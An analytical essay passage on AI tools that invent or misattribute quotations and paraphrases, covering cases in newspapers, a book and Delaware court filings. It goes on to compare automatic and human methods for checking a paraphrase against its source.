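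Chatbots may resist well-known falsehoods better. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Journalists often publish corrections of such propaganda, and chatbots can find those corrections online. Journalists are less likely to have corrected a small mistake about who said what in yesterday's news.

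## Published cases of invented quotations and positions

In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected a quotation that an AI tool had written, 17 days after publishing it. The quotation appeared in an April 14 article about how Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority in parliament. Some Conservative members had left their party to join Carney's Liberals. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that "these turncoats" should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow".

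### A summary printed as a quotation

A reader named Iris seems to have been the first to notice, according to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. On April 15 Iris replied to the reporter's post on Bluesky, saying that the remark did not appear in Poilievre's March speeches. By then the quotation was also in the printed newspaper, on page A7, according to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times replaced it on May 1. A spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

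In their note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors admit that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views that AI had "rendered as a quotation", and that the reporter should have checked it. They add that Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in the speech that the article now quotes. The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had asked the tool for Poilievre's latest public remarks. It returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a partial transcript. The Times would not name the tool.

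The invented remark was called a summary, but it differs in substance from the quotation that replaced it. Poilievre said in April that when a member switches parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". That would let voters remove the member, whereas the invented remark demands that members leave immediately of their own accord. A critic who answered that nobody can organise a by-election overnight would refute only the invented version. Even without quotation marks, the invented remark would be a poor paraphrase of the April passage, although Poilievre may have demanded by-elections on some other occasion.

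People tend to check what surprises them. If the tool had quoted Poilievre congratulating the members who left, the reporter or an editor would probably have looked for the speech, but an angry remark about defectors is what readers would expect from their former leader. Because a model draws on its training, its inventions will often fit a politician's reputation. The link to a video may have made the quotation look better sourced, but only someone who watched the speech would have found that he never said those words in it.

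### Invented, altered and misplaced words

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in the same month as the Times's correction. Within a week, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts the newspaper had reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later reported that 26 quotations had failed checking.

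Four of the people quoted told the Times what was wrong:

| Person quoted | Fault | Is it fair as a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Invented: she never said it | Unclear, but she disliked how it made her sound |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Invented: two quotations do not appear in the book cited | No, she rejects both |
| Lee McIntyre, philosophy researcher | Partly invented: the first half is genuine and the second is not | Yes, in his opinion |
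| Meredith Broussard, university professor | Wrong source: she said it in a radio interview, not in the book cited | Yes, the words are hers |

It is fair to hold Broussard to her quotation wherever she said it, so the error mainly affects readers who look for it in her book. McIntyre said that the ideas in his quotation were consistent with his work, and that someone might describe his work that way without the quotation marks. Barrett's case is the most serious, because the invented words attribute to her claims that she denies. For example, she is quoted as saying that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", which implies that they are partly reactions. Barrett holds that they are not reactions at all, so a critic could use the sentence to accuse her of contradicting her own theory.

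Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. That may explain the altered wording in McIntyre's half-genuine quotation, but it cannot explain a quotation like Swisher's if there was no original remark to alter.

Peter Vandermeersch, a senior figure at the European publisher Mediahuis, said he had misquoted people because he trusted AI summaries of reports and wrote from them. He apologised for putting words into people's mouths and said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people he misquoted, rejects that explanation because there was no original remark to paraphrase. The writer searched for one and found only a speech by somebody else that quoted the writer on a different subject.

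### How the errors escaped notice

Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By his account, the editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links, false reference numbers and quotations without a source. Some errors that "read cleanly" survived because only a comparison with the source would have revealed them.

Reviewers who know the source can still miss an error. The American newspaper company McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. In *Erroneous AI*, Setty (2026) describes a rewritten story that the *Sacramento Bee* published in April 2026, in which one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of harming them. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error. Setty suggests that the tool may have made this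 more likely by giving them extra text to check against their notes. The newspaper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

These cases show that false attributions can get past experienced reporters and editors, but not how often this happens. Each was found because somebody looked, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or how many AI-supplied quotations were correct. The closest figure to a rate comes from Vandermeersch's newsletter, where a Dutch freelancer found quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated in 15 of 53 posts, but that covers only one writer, whom the freelancer already suspected. Dividing Rosenbaum's 26 quotations by the book's more than 400 citations would not give a rate either, because a citation need not be a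 quotation. The broadcasters' audit could measure rates of faulty quotations because the journalists rated the good answers as well as the bad ones.

### False law without quotation marks

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer responded to a complaint about invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks. The case is a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The judge, Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, set out what happened in an order of July 1:

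- On January 22, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief.
- On January 27, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law.
- On January 28, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted having used an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. It no longer had quotation marks around the false statements, but the statements were still there.
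- On January 29, after the defendants objected again, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments.

Will's main example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision. The corrected brief cited it to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others, almost always have financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. The case is real, as the lawyer had said, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, and Will found that it does not contain the principle. The lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". Will ordered him to explain why, and to say whether he had personally read the decisions before filing the correction.

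A false paraphrase of a court decision may do even more damage than an invented quotation, because lawyers usually need the decision's holding, the ruling on a point of law that decided the case. Later courts may follow a holding however a lawyer words it. The Delaware Court of Chancery had already encountered invented quotations in an earlier case, where a motion quoted *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* as ruling that a party "cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" (suspend the exchange of evidence). *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the quotation in any case. Even without the quotation marks, the motion would have cited *Deutsch* for a rule that decision did not discuss.

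The lawyer in *Leiske* and his firm apologised and asked the court not to punish them, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, writes that the lawyer chaired the firm's committee on AI and was leading a test of the search tool Perplexity Enterprise. He had left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI.

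A false holding can also come from real words in a real decision. Before ruling, judges usually report what each side argued, so a decision contains many claims that the court does not accept. Will's order, for example, reports the lawyer's complaint that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will rejects this because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. If a legal research tool summarised the order as "The court said that lawyers should discuss AI errors with each other before reporting them," it would attribute to the court an argument that the court rejected. Checking quotations for an exact match would not expose the mistake if the tool quoted the lawyer correctly. Gemini made a similar error when it counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics whose views SVT had reported.

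### Views that nobody holds

Three of the false quotations in Rosenbaum's book reject one claim in order to assert another: that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth", but how we construct it; that an AI model is not bound by any ethical framework, but by its training data; and that falsehood serves "not to misinform, but to displace truth". It is not always clear that anybody holds the rejected claim. When nobody does, the sentence contains a small hollow man, a straw man attributed to no one in particular.

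Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied one form of this, "X rather than Y". They compared 4,744 language technology papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, and had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-6 Sol then rated whether each author presented the rejected alternative, Y, favourably or unfavourably.

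| Papers | Uses per 1,000 words | Share of uses that disparage Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers, 2019 | 0.13 | 42% |
| Real papers, 2026 | 0.99 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 0.08–0.28 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62–1.80 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98–2.24 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72–1.06 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75–1.03 | 51% |

For the models, the lower rate is for papers based on titles from 2019, and the higher rate is for papers based on titles from 2026. The rates come from first drafts, but the GPT models' shares in the last column include some revised drafts. Many of the real papers from 2026 were probably written with AI help, though the researchers could not tell which. They used Claude to draft parts of their own paper, then removed ten uses of "rather than" from it.

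Because a disparaged alternative is not necessarily a straw man, the researchers wrote a separate rule for coding straw men. An alternative counts as one if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. This includes absolute claims, errors, cheating and simplifications that nobody currently uses. Existing methods and common defaults do not count, because a reader might assume that the author had chosen them. In "evidence of an effect rather than universal superiority", the alternative would count because no serious researcher claims universal superiority.

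Four people applied the rule to 121 uses from the 2026 papers. One of them had earlier labelled 41 of these annoying and the other 80 acceptable. The other three coders, who did not see those labels, judged on average 28% of the annoying uses and 12% of the acceptable ones to be straw men. But they disagreed widely about which uses qualified. One coder found straw men in 7 of 110 uses and another in 34 of 92.

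This is fair evidence that straw men are part of what irritates readers, but it is not an estimate of how common they are, because the researchers deliberately included many annoying uses. Nobody applied the rule to the papers written by models, so the case against AI-written prose is indirect. Recent models use the phrase much more than authors did in 2019, and the newer GPT models also disparage the alternative more often. The Claude models do not disparage it more than the real papers their titles were based on, so a model can use the phrase often without being harsher about the alternative.

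The researchers suspect that training on people's preferences encourages the habit. In two collections of rated answers, the odds that a rater would choose an answer were 24% and 37% higher if it contained "rather than", after allowing for length. A single contrast may seem careful, and readers get irritated only when contrasts recur throughout a paper. However, the open model Tülu 3 didn't use the phrase more often after this kind of training, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

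One type of contrast, the "disavowal", matters particularly for paraphrase. In a disavowal, authors qualify the status of their own claim, often by declining to make a stronger one, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Zamaraeva and colleagues found no disavowals in two samples of 40 and 50 uses from 2019, but disavowals made up 11% of a sample from 2026 and 28% of a sample from GPT-5.6 Sol. In papers by Claude models, the share rose from 11% in first drafts to 23% after the models revised them in response to a critical review.

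When a model adds a disavowal to a paraphrase, it attributes that disavowal to the speaker. Suppose a member of a drug committee wants to wait for the second trial and says nothing about whether the drug is dangerous. A model writes, "The speaker wants to wait for the second trial rather than claiming that the drug is dangerous." The model may have added the contrast to prevent a straw man. But if the committee member raises a worry about side effects at the next meeting, anyone who read the paraphrase may think that she has changed her position.

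## Automatic checks of a paraphrase against its source

A text search of a transcript of Pierre Poilievre's speech would have shown that it didn't contain the words the *New York Times* quoted. The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* had no quotation for such a search to check, because the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks. To check a paraphrase, software has to compare meanings, which it does much less reliably than it compares words.

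### Matching quotations word for word

A quotation check has four steps:

1. Extract the words between quotation marks and the name of the person quoted.
2. Remove differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and line breaks.
3. Search the source text for the same sequence of words.
4. If the words are there, confirm that the named person said them.

Searching the source for a quotation's exact words catches both invented and altered quotations. Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's complaint about "savage pay cuts" shares only five of its ten words with what she told the BBC, so the search would fail. Some genuine quotations would fail too, because translators choose their own words, editors shorten quotations, and two transcripts of one speech often differ in small ways. Software can allow for this by accepting near matches, but it could then accept "We should not wait for the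 second trial" as a match for "We should wait for the second trial", which means the opposite.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but without it the "balanced and fair" quotation that ChatGPT wrongly attributed to President Zelensky would pass, because the cited article contained those words. A quotation can also pass all four steps and still lose the speaker's point, as in a report that the drug committee member "talked about 'approving this drug'".

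### Word overlap and similarity scores

A fair paraphrase may share few words with its source, so some measures count partial overlap. One version of ROUGE-2, the two-word measure from the doughnut example, is:

2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the source + pairs in the restatement)

The committee member's remark was "We should wait for the second trial before approving this drug, because the first enrolled only 120 people." It contains 17 pairs. Four restatements score as follows:

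| Restatement | Shared pairs | Score | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "not" added before "wait" | 16 | 0.91 | No |
| The same sentence, but ending "because the first failed" | 13 | 0.84 | No |
| "The speaker wants to hold off approval until the results of the second trial are in, since the first had only 120 participants" | 4 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "The speaker says that no committee should ever approve a drug on the strength of one trial" | 0 | 0.00 | No |

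The two highest scores go to restatements that reverse the conclusion or invent a reason. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research by Schumann and colleagues suggesting that straw men are more persuasive when their wording closely resembles the argument they distort, and an overlap score would rate those straw men highest.

Other scores compare meanings. A model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives sentences with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors R and N, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

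cos(R, N) = (R · N) / (|R| × |N|)

Some automatic checks represent the source and the paraphrase as vectors and score how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction. The score can stay high when a paraphrase replaces "people" with "participants". But it can also be high when the paraphrase denies what the source claims, because a claim and its denial are about the same subject. These scores are therefore better for finding the part of a source that a paraphrase refers to than for deciding whether the paraphrase is accurate.

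### Entailment models

An entailment model can check a paraphrase by classifying whether the source entails it, contradicts it or does neither. The model can therefore detect an added "not" that barely changes an overlap score.

Developers usually train these models on short pairs of sentences, but a source text may run to many pages. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes how one well-known tool, SummaC, handles long texts by working on single sentences. This method can miss the support for some claims because it is spread across two sentences. Suppose the committee member mentions the first trial's 120 participants at the start of a speech and the second trial's 3,000 at the end. "The speaker points out that the second trial is much larger" is a reasonable summary, but neither sentence supports it alone.

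The tool InFusE first retrieves the relevant parts of the document and then tests for entailment. It did badly on the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, flagging about 44% of the supported sentences but only 38% of the fabricated or contradictory ones.

### Splitting a paraphrase into claims

A long sentence can be mostly right, so many checkers first divide it into single claims. Take the paraphrase "The speaker wants to wait for the second trial because the first was too small and doctors were worried about side effects." It contains at least these claims:

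- The speaker wants to wait for the second trial.
- The speaker thinks that the first trial was too small.
- The speaker says that doctors were worried about side effects.

The checker then looks for a passage in the source that supports each claim. It should accept the first, may accept the second as implied, and should reject the third. Checking the claims separately shows which one is wrong, while a single verdict on the whole sentence would show only that it contains an error.

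Splitting a paraphrase into separate claims can also remove the reasoning that connects them. A paraphrase that gave the right claims but connected them wrongly would then pass. The checker needs additional claims about the reasoning, such as "The speaker gives the size of the first trial as a reason for waiting." Each claim also has to keep the speaker's name. If the software shortens the third claim to "Doctors were worried about side effects", it may find a passage that confirms the worry, though the speaker never mentioned it.

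If the paraphrase cites a passage for each claim, the checker should test the claim against that passage. In an example from *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary says that a company called Saffron Edge provides cloud services and cites the third source passage. That passage is about Miami-Dade's in-house cloud and never mentions the company. A reader might assume from the citation that somebody had checked the claim.

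A checker is also more likely to raise a false alarm when a paraphrase contains more claims. If it flags 6% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of flagging at least one claim in a paraphrase whose ten claims are all sound.

Some newer tools check single words instead of claims. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines nine test sets in which people marked the unsupported stretches of a model's answer, and reports the share of unsupported words in each set. That share is a poor measure of how serious a misattribution is. If only "manufacturer" is wrong in "The manufacturer wants to wait for the second trial, because the first enrolled only 120 people," just one of the 16 words is unsupported, but the entire argument is attributed to the wrong party.

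### A second model as judge

General-purpose language models can do all of this in one step. The user supplies the source, the paraphrase and a definition of support, and asks for a verdict. Ding and colleagues compared such judges with MiniCheck and Lynx, which are models trained specifically to detect unsupported statements, and with several other methods:

| Checker | Bad sentences caught | Good sentences wrongly flagged | Flags that were right |
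|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 72% | 5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 6% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 6% | 68% |
| Lynx 70B | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| InFusE | 38% | 44% | 14% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 26% | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | under 1% | 90% |

"Bad" sentences are those the annotators labelled fabricated or contradictory. The middle column is calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad sentences caught and the share of good sentences passed.

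GPT-5 was the best judge but still missed more than a quarter of the bad sentences. Two features of the test may have raised its score. The annotators rechecked labels after disagreements with five models, including GPT-5, so the final labels may be biased towards its judgements. The version with web pages also searched the pages that the annotators had saved while labelling, which an ordinary user would not have.

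The source texts, however, were unusually hard. They came from FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries of 75 articles. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench uses articles on which automatic checkers often disagreed. Four open models judging the summaries agreed with FaithBench's human labels 61% to 78% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. Newer models have since replaced most of the judges in both tests.

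An editor can also use a judge to decide which sentences need no further checking. GPT-5 with web pages rated more than 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were bad. The editor could accept that risk and check only the rest.

These scores depend on human labels, which *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best standard for judging automatic measures, although they take a long time to produce. The labels can also be wrong, and some of the rules for assigning them don't suit attribution. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so they allow a summary to state its content as fact. By that rule, Copilot made no error when it presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact, but the broadcasters' audit counted the answer as an error.

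### Harmless, doubtful and wrong

Most tests classify each sentence as either faithful or unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* describes a case in which experts had scored summaries of chemistry papers, and a later benchmark counted a summary as faithful only if most of the experts had given it the maximum score. A summary with one small flaw would get the same label as one that was mostly invented.

FaithBench uses three labels for unsupported content: "benign" if it is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, "unwanted" if it is contradictory or unsupported, and "questionable" if it could be either. SHAM-Bench later reduced these labels to a yes or no, which removes the distinctions between them but makes FaithBench easier to combine with other collections.

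Ding and colleagues think that FaithBench's definitions are too vague, and replaced them with the stricter labels "out-dependent" and "ambiguous". One label they changed was for a summary of an article about a Russian jet that Turkey shot down. The article reports that Turkey "insists" the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", while Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace. In the model's summary, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's annotators labelled this "unwanted", but Ding and colleagues relabelled it "ambiguous" because the meaning depends on what "its" refers to. The original label seems better for an attribution, because on any natural reading Turkey meant its own airspace, and the summary has Turkey concede Russia's point.

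"Benign" is also a misleading label for a true fact that a model wrongly credits to the speaker. Model judges are weak at detecting such additions. In Ding and colleagues' test, every judge missed most of the sentences that depended on outside knowledge, usually classifying them as supported. With the web pages, GPT-5 was right more often when it used the out-dependent label, but it did not find more of those sentences. A model may fail to flag a fact as missing from the source if the fact was in its training data.

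### Strict and loose tests

The harder problem is what to do with claims that a speaker implied. A strict test accepts a claim only if the source text entails it. A loose test accepts any claim that fits the source and sounds plausible. Applied to the remark about the drug trial, they give these results:

| Claim attributed to the speaker | Strict test | Loose test | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first trial enrolled fewer than 200 people | Accept | Accept | Yes |
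| 120 people are too few to justify approval | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Small trials usually miss dangerous side effects | Reject | Accept | No |
| The committee should approve the drug before the second trial | Reject | Reject | No |

Each test gets three of the four claims right, but they fail on different ones. The strict test rejects the unstated premise that the argument needs, and the loose test accepts an invented one. Setting the threshold somewhere between them does not solve the problem, because neither premise is entailed and the invented one may sound just as plausible. To separate them, a checker would need the kind of explanation Grice asked for. Mentioning the 120 participants would be odd if the number didn't matter, but not if the speaker had no opinion about side effects.

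Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, a claim that the speaker conveyed indirectly might count as supported, because they treat knowledge of how people use language, including pragmatics, as part of the document. However, their published example of implicit support is a plain deduction. The document mentions that the 2007 World Championships were also awarded without bidding, and the summary says that this was not the first time.

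The judge model Prometheus 2 made both kinds of mistake when Calvo Figueras and Agerri used it to grade critical questions. It wrongly accepted the question that misread Donald Trump's jibe about the mainstream media. It was also too strict with a question about a passage in which Hillary Clinton mentioned Bill Clinton's policies together with the economic growth of the 1990s. The question assumed that she saw the policies as a cause of the growth. Prometheus's feedback was that she had not said so and that the question seemed to attack an argument she wasn't making. The annotators thought she had implied the connection, because mentioning the two together would otherwise have been pointless.

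### How well models grade critical questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked Prometheus 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, following written guidelines. None of the models reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, which is close to chance. Two people using the guidelines had reached 0.54, so the task was difficult but feasible. Simpler prompts, worked examples and extra training barely helped. Prometheus mostly rated questions too highly. It labelled 25% of the questions useful when people had judged them invalid, and another 23.5% useful when people had judged them unhelpful.

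Matching each question to ones that people had already labelled worked better. The researchers had about 24 of these reference questions, R₁, R₂ and so on, for each text in the test, and labelled a new question, N, by this rule:

label(N) = the label of the Rⱼ with the highest cos(Rⱼ, N), if that is above a threshold T; otherwise "not able to evaluate"

The cosine method used a threshold of 0.65. In another version, a language model decided which reference question, if any, asked for the same information. Claude had the highest kappa, at 0.57, compared with 0.45 for Gemma and 0.40 for the cosine method.

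The 0.57 measures agreement with a person who did the same matching and could also answer that nothing matched. Claude and the cosine method each left about 35% of the questions without a label. When a person labelled the unmatched questions too, Claude's kappa fell to 0.28. The researchers then added 1,326 labelled questions from a competition, which gave them about 69 per text. This raised Claude's kappa to 0.41 and the cosine method's to 0.48.

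Matching is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of texts, but it can't check a paraphrase of a new speech, which has no labelled references. A judge then has to work from the text alone, as the three models did when they scored below 0.1. All three date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

Model judges agree with people more often when the question is more concrete. GPT-5.2 caught nearly all the statements that Microsoft's researchers had deliberately attributed to the wrong speaker, and a human expert usually agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about which of two reconstructed arguments was more faithful. A high score on either task is weak evidence that a model can tell an implied premise from an invented one.

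### Why a fallacy detector needs the original position

Fallacy detectors are programs that label flawed arguments, often including straw men. Most examine only the passage being checked. Suppose a critic writes, "The speaker thinks that no committee should ever approve a drug on the strength of one trial. That would deny treatment to patients with rare diseases." If the speaker proposed that rule, the objection is fair. If the speaker only made the remark about 120 people, it is a straw man. The critic's words are identical in both cases, so a detector given only those words must give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

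The passage alone can establish only two of Johnson and Blair's three conditions for a straw man. The third is that the speaker's real position differs from the one attributed to them, and only the source text can show that.

Recent benchmarks seldom supply that text:

- *ArgBench* includes two general tests of fallacy detection. One gives the model a single conclusion and the other a single unit of argument.
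- In Helwe and colleagues' short example of a straw man, a critic reports that someone wants better internet security and then dismisses "his panic about hackers". The reader learns the original claim only from the critic. Some of their longer texts, from Reddit discussions, do include the previous post.
- Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, use machine-written fallacies to test whether models can be talked out of correct answers. Their straw-man items contain no text by an opponent.

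One of Shen and colleagues' items is an argument that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The first part distorts the case for oxygen by having unnamed "proponents" point to water and air, which are not part of the crust. The second part gives a real argument for oxygen, that it makes up 46% of the crust by weight, followed by a poor analogy against it. Only the first part is clearly a straw man, but the label covers both. A reader needs to know what the other side argues to tell them apart.

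People also find fallacies hard to label. *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) is a collection of 7,706 comments on news articles. Two experts checked 237 of them and disagreed mostly about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, and less about which one. Their agreement on "no fallacy" was low, with a kappa of 0.28. The collection covers eight types of fallacy, but not the straw man.

Detectors trained on such collections may learn to recognise a type of argument without learning to judge it. Citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, while citing a talk-show host is a fallacy, but both are appeals to an authority. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked at 183 comments that four benchmarks class as free of fallacies. Only three were sound arguments of the same type as one of the fallacies. The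 researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write several hundred more, and measured how often detectors wrongly flagged them:

| Detector | Benchmark's own valid comments flagged | Sound arguments of a fallacy's type flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Three people checked 72 of the new arguments and confirmed 67 as valid, so hidden fallacies can't explain much of the difference. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it contained, both Claude models flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary comments.

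A further comparison gives stronger evidence that the detectors respond to the type of fallacy. The researchers had Gemini write arguments on the same topics as the original fallacies but of a different type. The trained classifier identified the new type correctly 85.9% of the time and labelled the arguments with the original type 0.4% of the time. The three language models showed the same pattern.

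Singh and colleagues did not test straw men. If detectors treat straw men like the cases that were tested, they will react to the pattern of restating a view and then attacking it, and will flag fair critics along with unfair ones. A proper test would keep the critic's passage the same and change only the speech it describes.

### How many flags are right

Even a good checker can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a set of paraphrases attributes 1,000 claims to speakers and 50 of the attributions are false. A checker catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These numbers are only illustrative:

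| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attributions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound attributions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right. In general, if p is the share of attributions that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is:

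c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The share of a checker's flags that are right depends heavily on how many sentences are bad. In Ding and colleagues' test, about one sentence in six was bad and 70% of GPT-5's flags were right. If GPT-5 caught bad sentences and wrongly flagged good ones at the same rates in a text where only 5% of sentences were bad, about 38% of its flags would be right. At 1%, about 11% would be. A checker will therefore tend to be less useful on a better summariser's work than its published accuracy suggests.

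A more cautious checker raises fewer false alarms but misses more false attributions. At DeepSeek-V3's rates, a checker given 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, would flag about 15. Of those flags, 11 would be correct, and the checker would miss the other 39 false attributions.

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. An editor who compares the 135 flagged claims with the source finds 40 of the 50 errors after reading less than a seventh of all the claims. Software that automatically deleted or rewrote every flagged claim would correct 40 false attributions, but it would also remove or change 95 sound ones, many of which might be fair accounts of what a speaker implied.

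## Checks by the speaker and by other readers

When software flags a claim that a speaker may only have implied, someone can ask the speaker. In 1960 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport based a rule of debate on this idea, requiring people to state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before criticising it. He credited it to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who had suggested in 1951 that a neutral third party could sometimes do the restating. A language model that explains one side of a dispute to the other does a similar job.

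### Rapoport's rule

The best-known version of the rule is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and is reprinted in *Rapoport's Rules*, an online encyclopedia entry. Dennett says critics should restate a position so clearly, vividly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." They should then list points of agreement and mention anything they have learned before they criticise. Dennett wrote this from memory of an old correspondence with Rapoport that now seems to be lost. The usual wording of Rapoport's rule is therefore a paraphrase, and it asks critics to make the other person grateful, when Rapoport wanted them to be satisfied.

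People can be grateful when a critic credits them with an argument they never made. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, notes that some writers confuse Dennett's rule with steelmanning, which means improving an opponent's argument. The rule requires only a fair and clear restatement. On that reading, a critic may state the drug committee member's point more clearly but may not add a reason for waiting.

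Dennett tried the rule on Robert Kane, a philosopher whose view of free will he rejects, and sent him a draft chapter. Kane replied that the treatment of his view was "extensive and generally fair", and more so than critics usually manage. Others whose views Dennett treated the same way were less cordial, and he suspects that criticism is sometimes harder to bear when it is fair. A speaker who is annoyed by a restatement may therefore still have been represented accurately.

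### The ideological Turing test

If the speaker is dead or doesn't reply, a checker can ask people who share the speaker's view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this kind in a post on Econlib (2011). In his ideological version of Alan Turing's test, a person tries to pass for someone with the opposite politics, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in the original.

The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't explain what liberals think. In response, Caplan offered to settle this by joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

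One commenter complained that Caplan had cut the words "In my experience with these things" from the start of Krugman's remark, which made it sound like a claim about all conservatives. If the commenter was right, Caplan overgeneralised his opponent's claim in the same post that proposed the test. Another commenter pointed out that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives, so the judges need to hold the view being imitated.

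Even readers who share the speaker's position can only say whether an argument is typical of their side. Suppose a model writes that the drug committee member wants to wait because small trials usually miss dangerous side effects. Other cautious members might all recognise that reasoning as their own and approve the paraphrase. But the model would still have invented the premise if this member was worried only about whether the drug works.

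### How well people describe their opponents

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a written version of the test on three topics that have divided people in Britain. They asked 600 people to write three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitation of an opponent's reason passed if the opponent's side rated it at least as highly as their average rating for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

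| Raters | Average for their own side's reasons | Average for opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Remainers (against Brexit) | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
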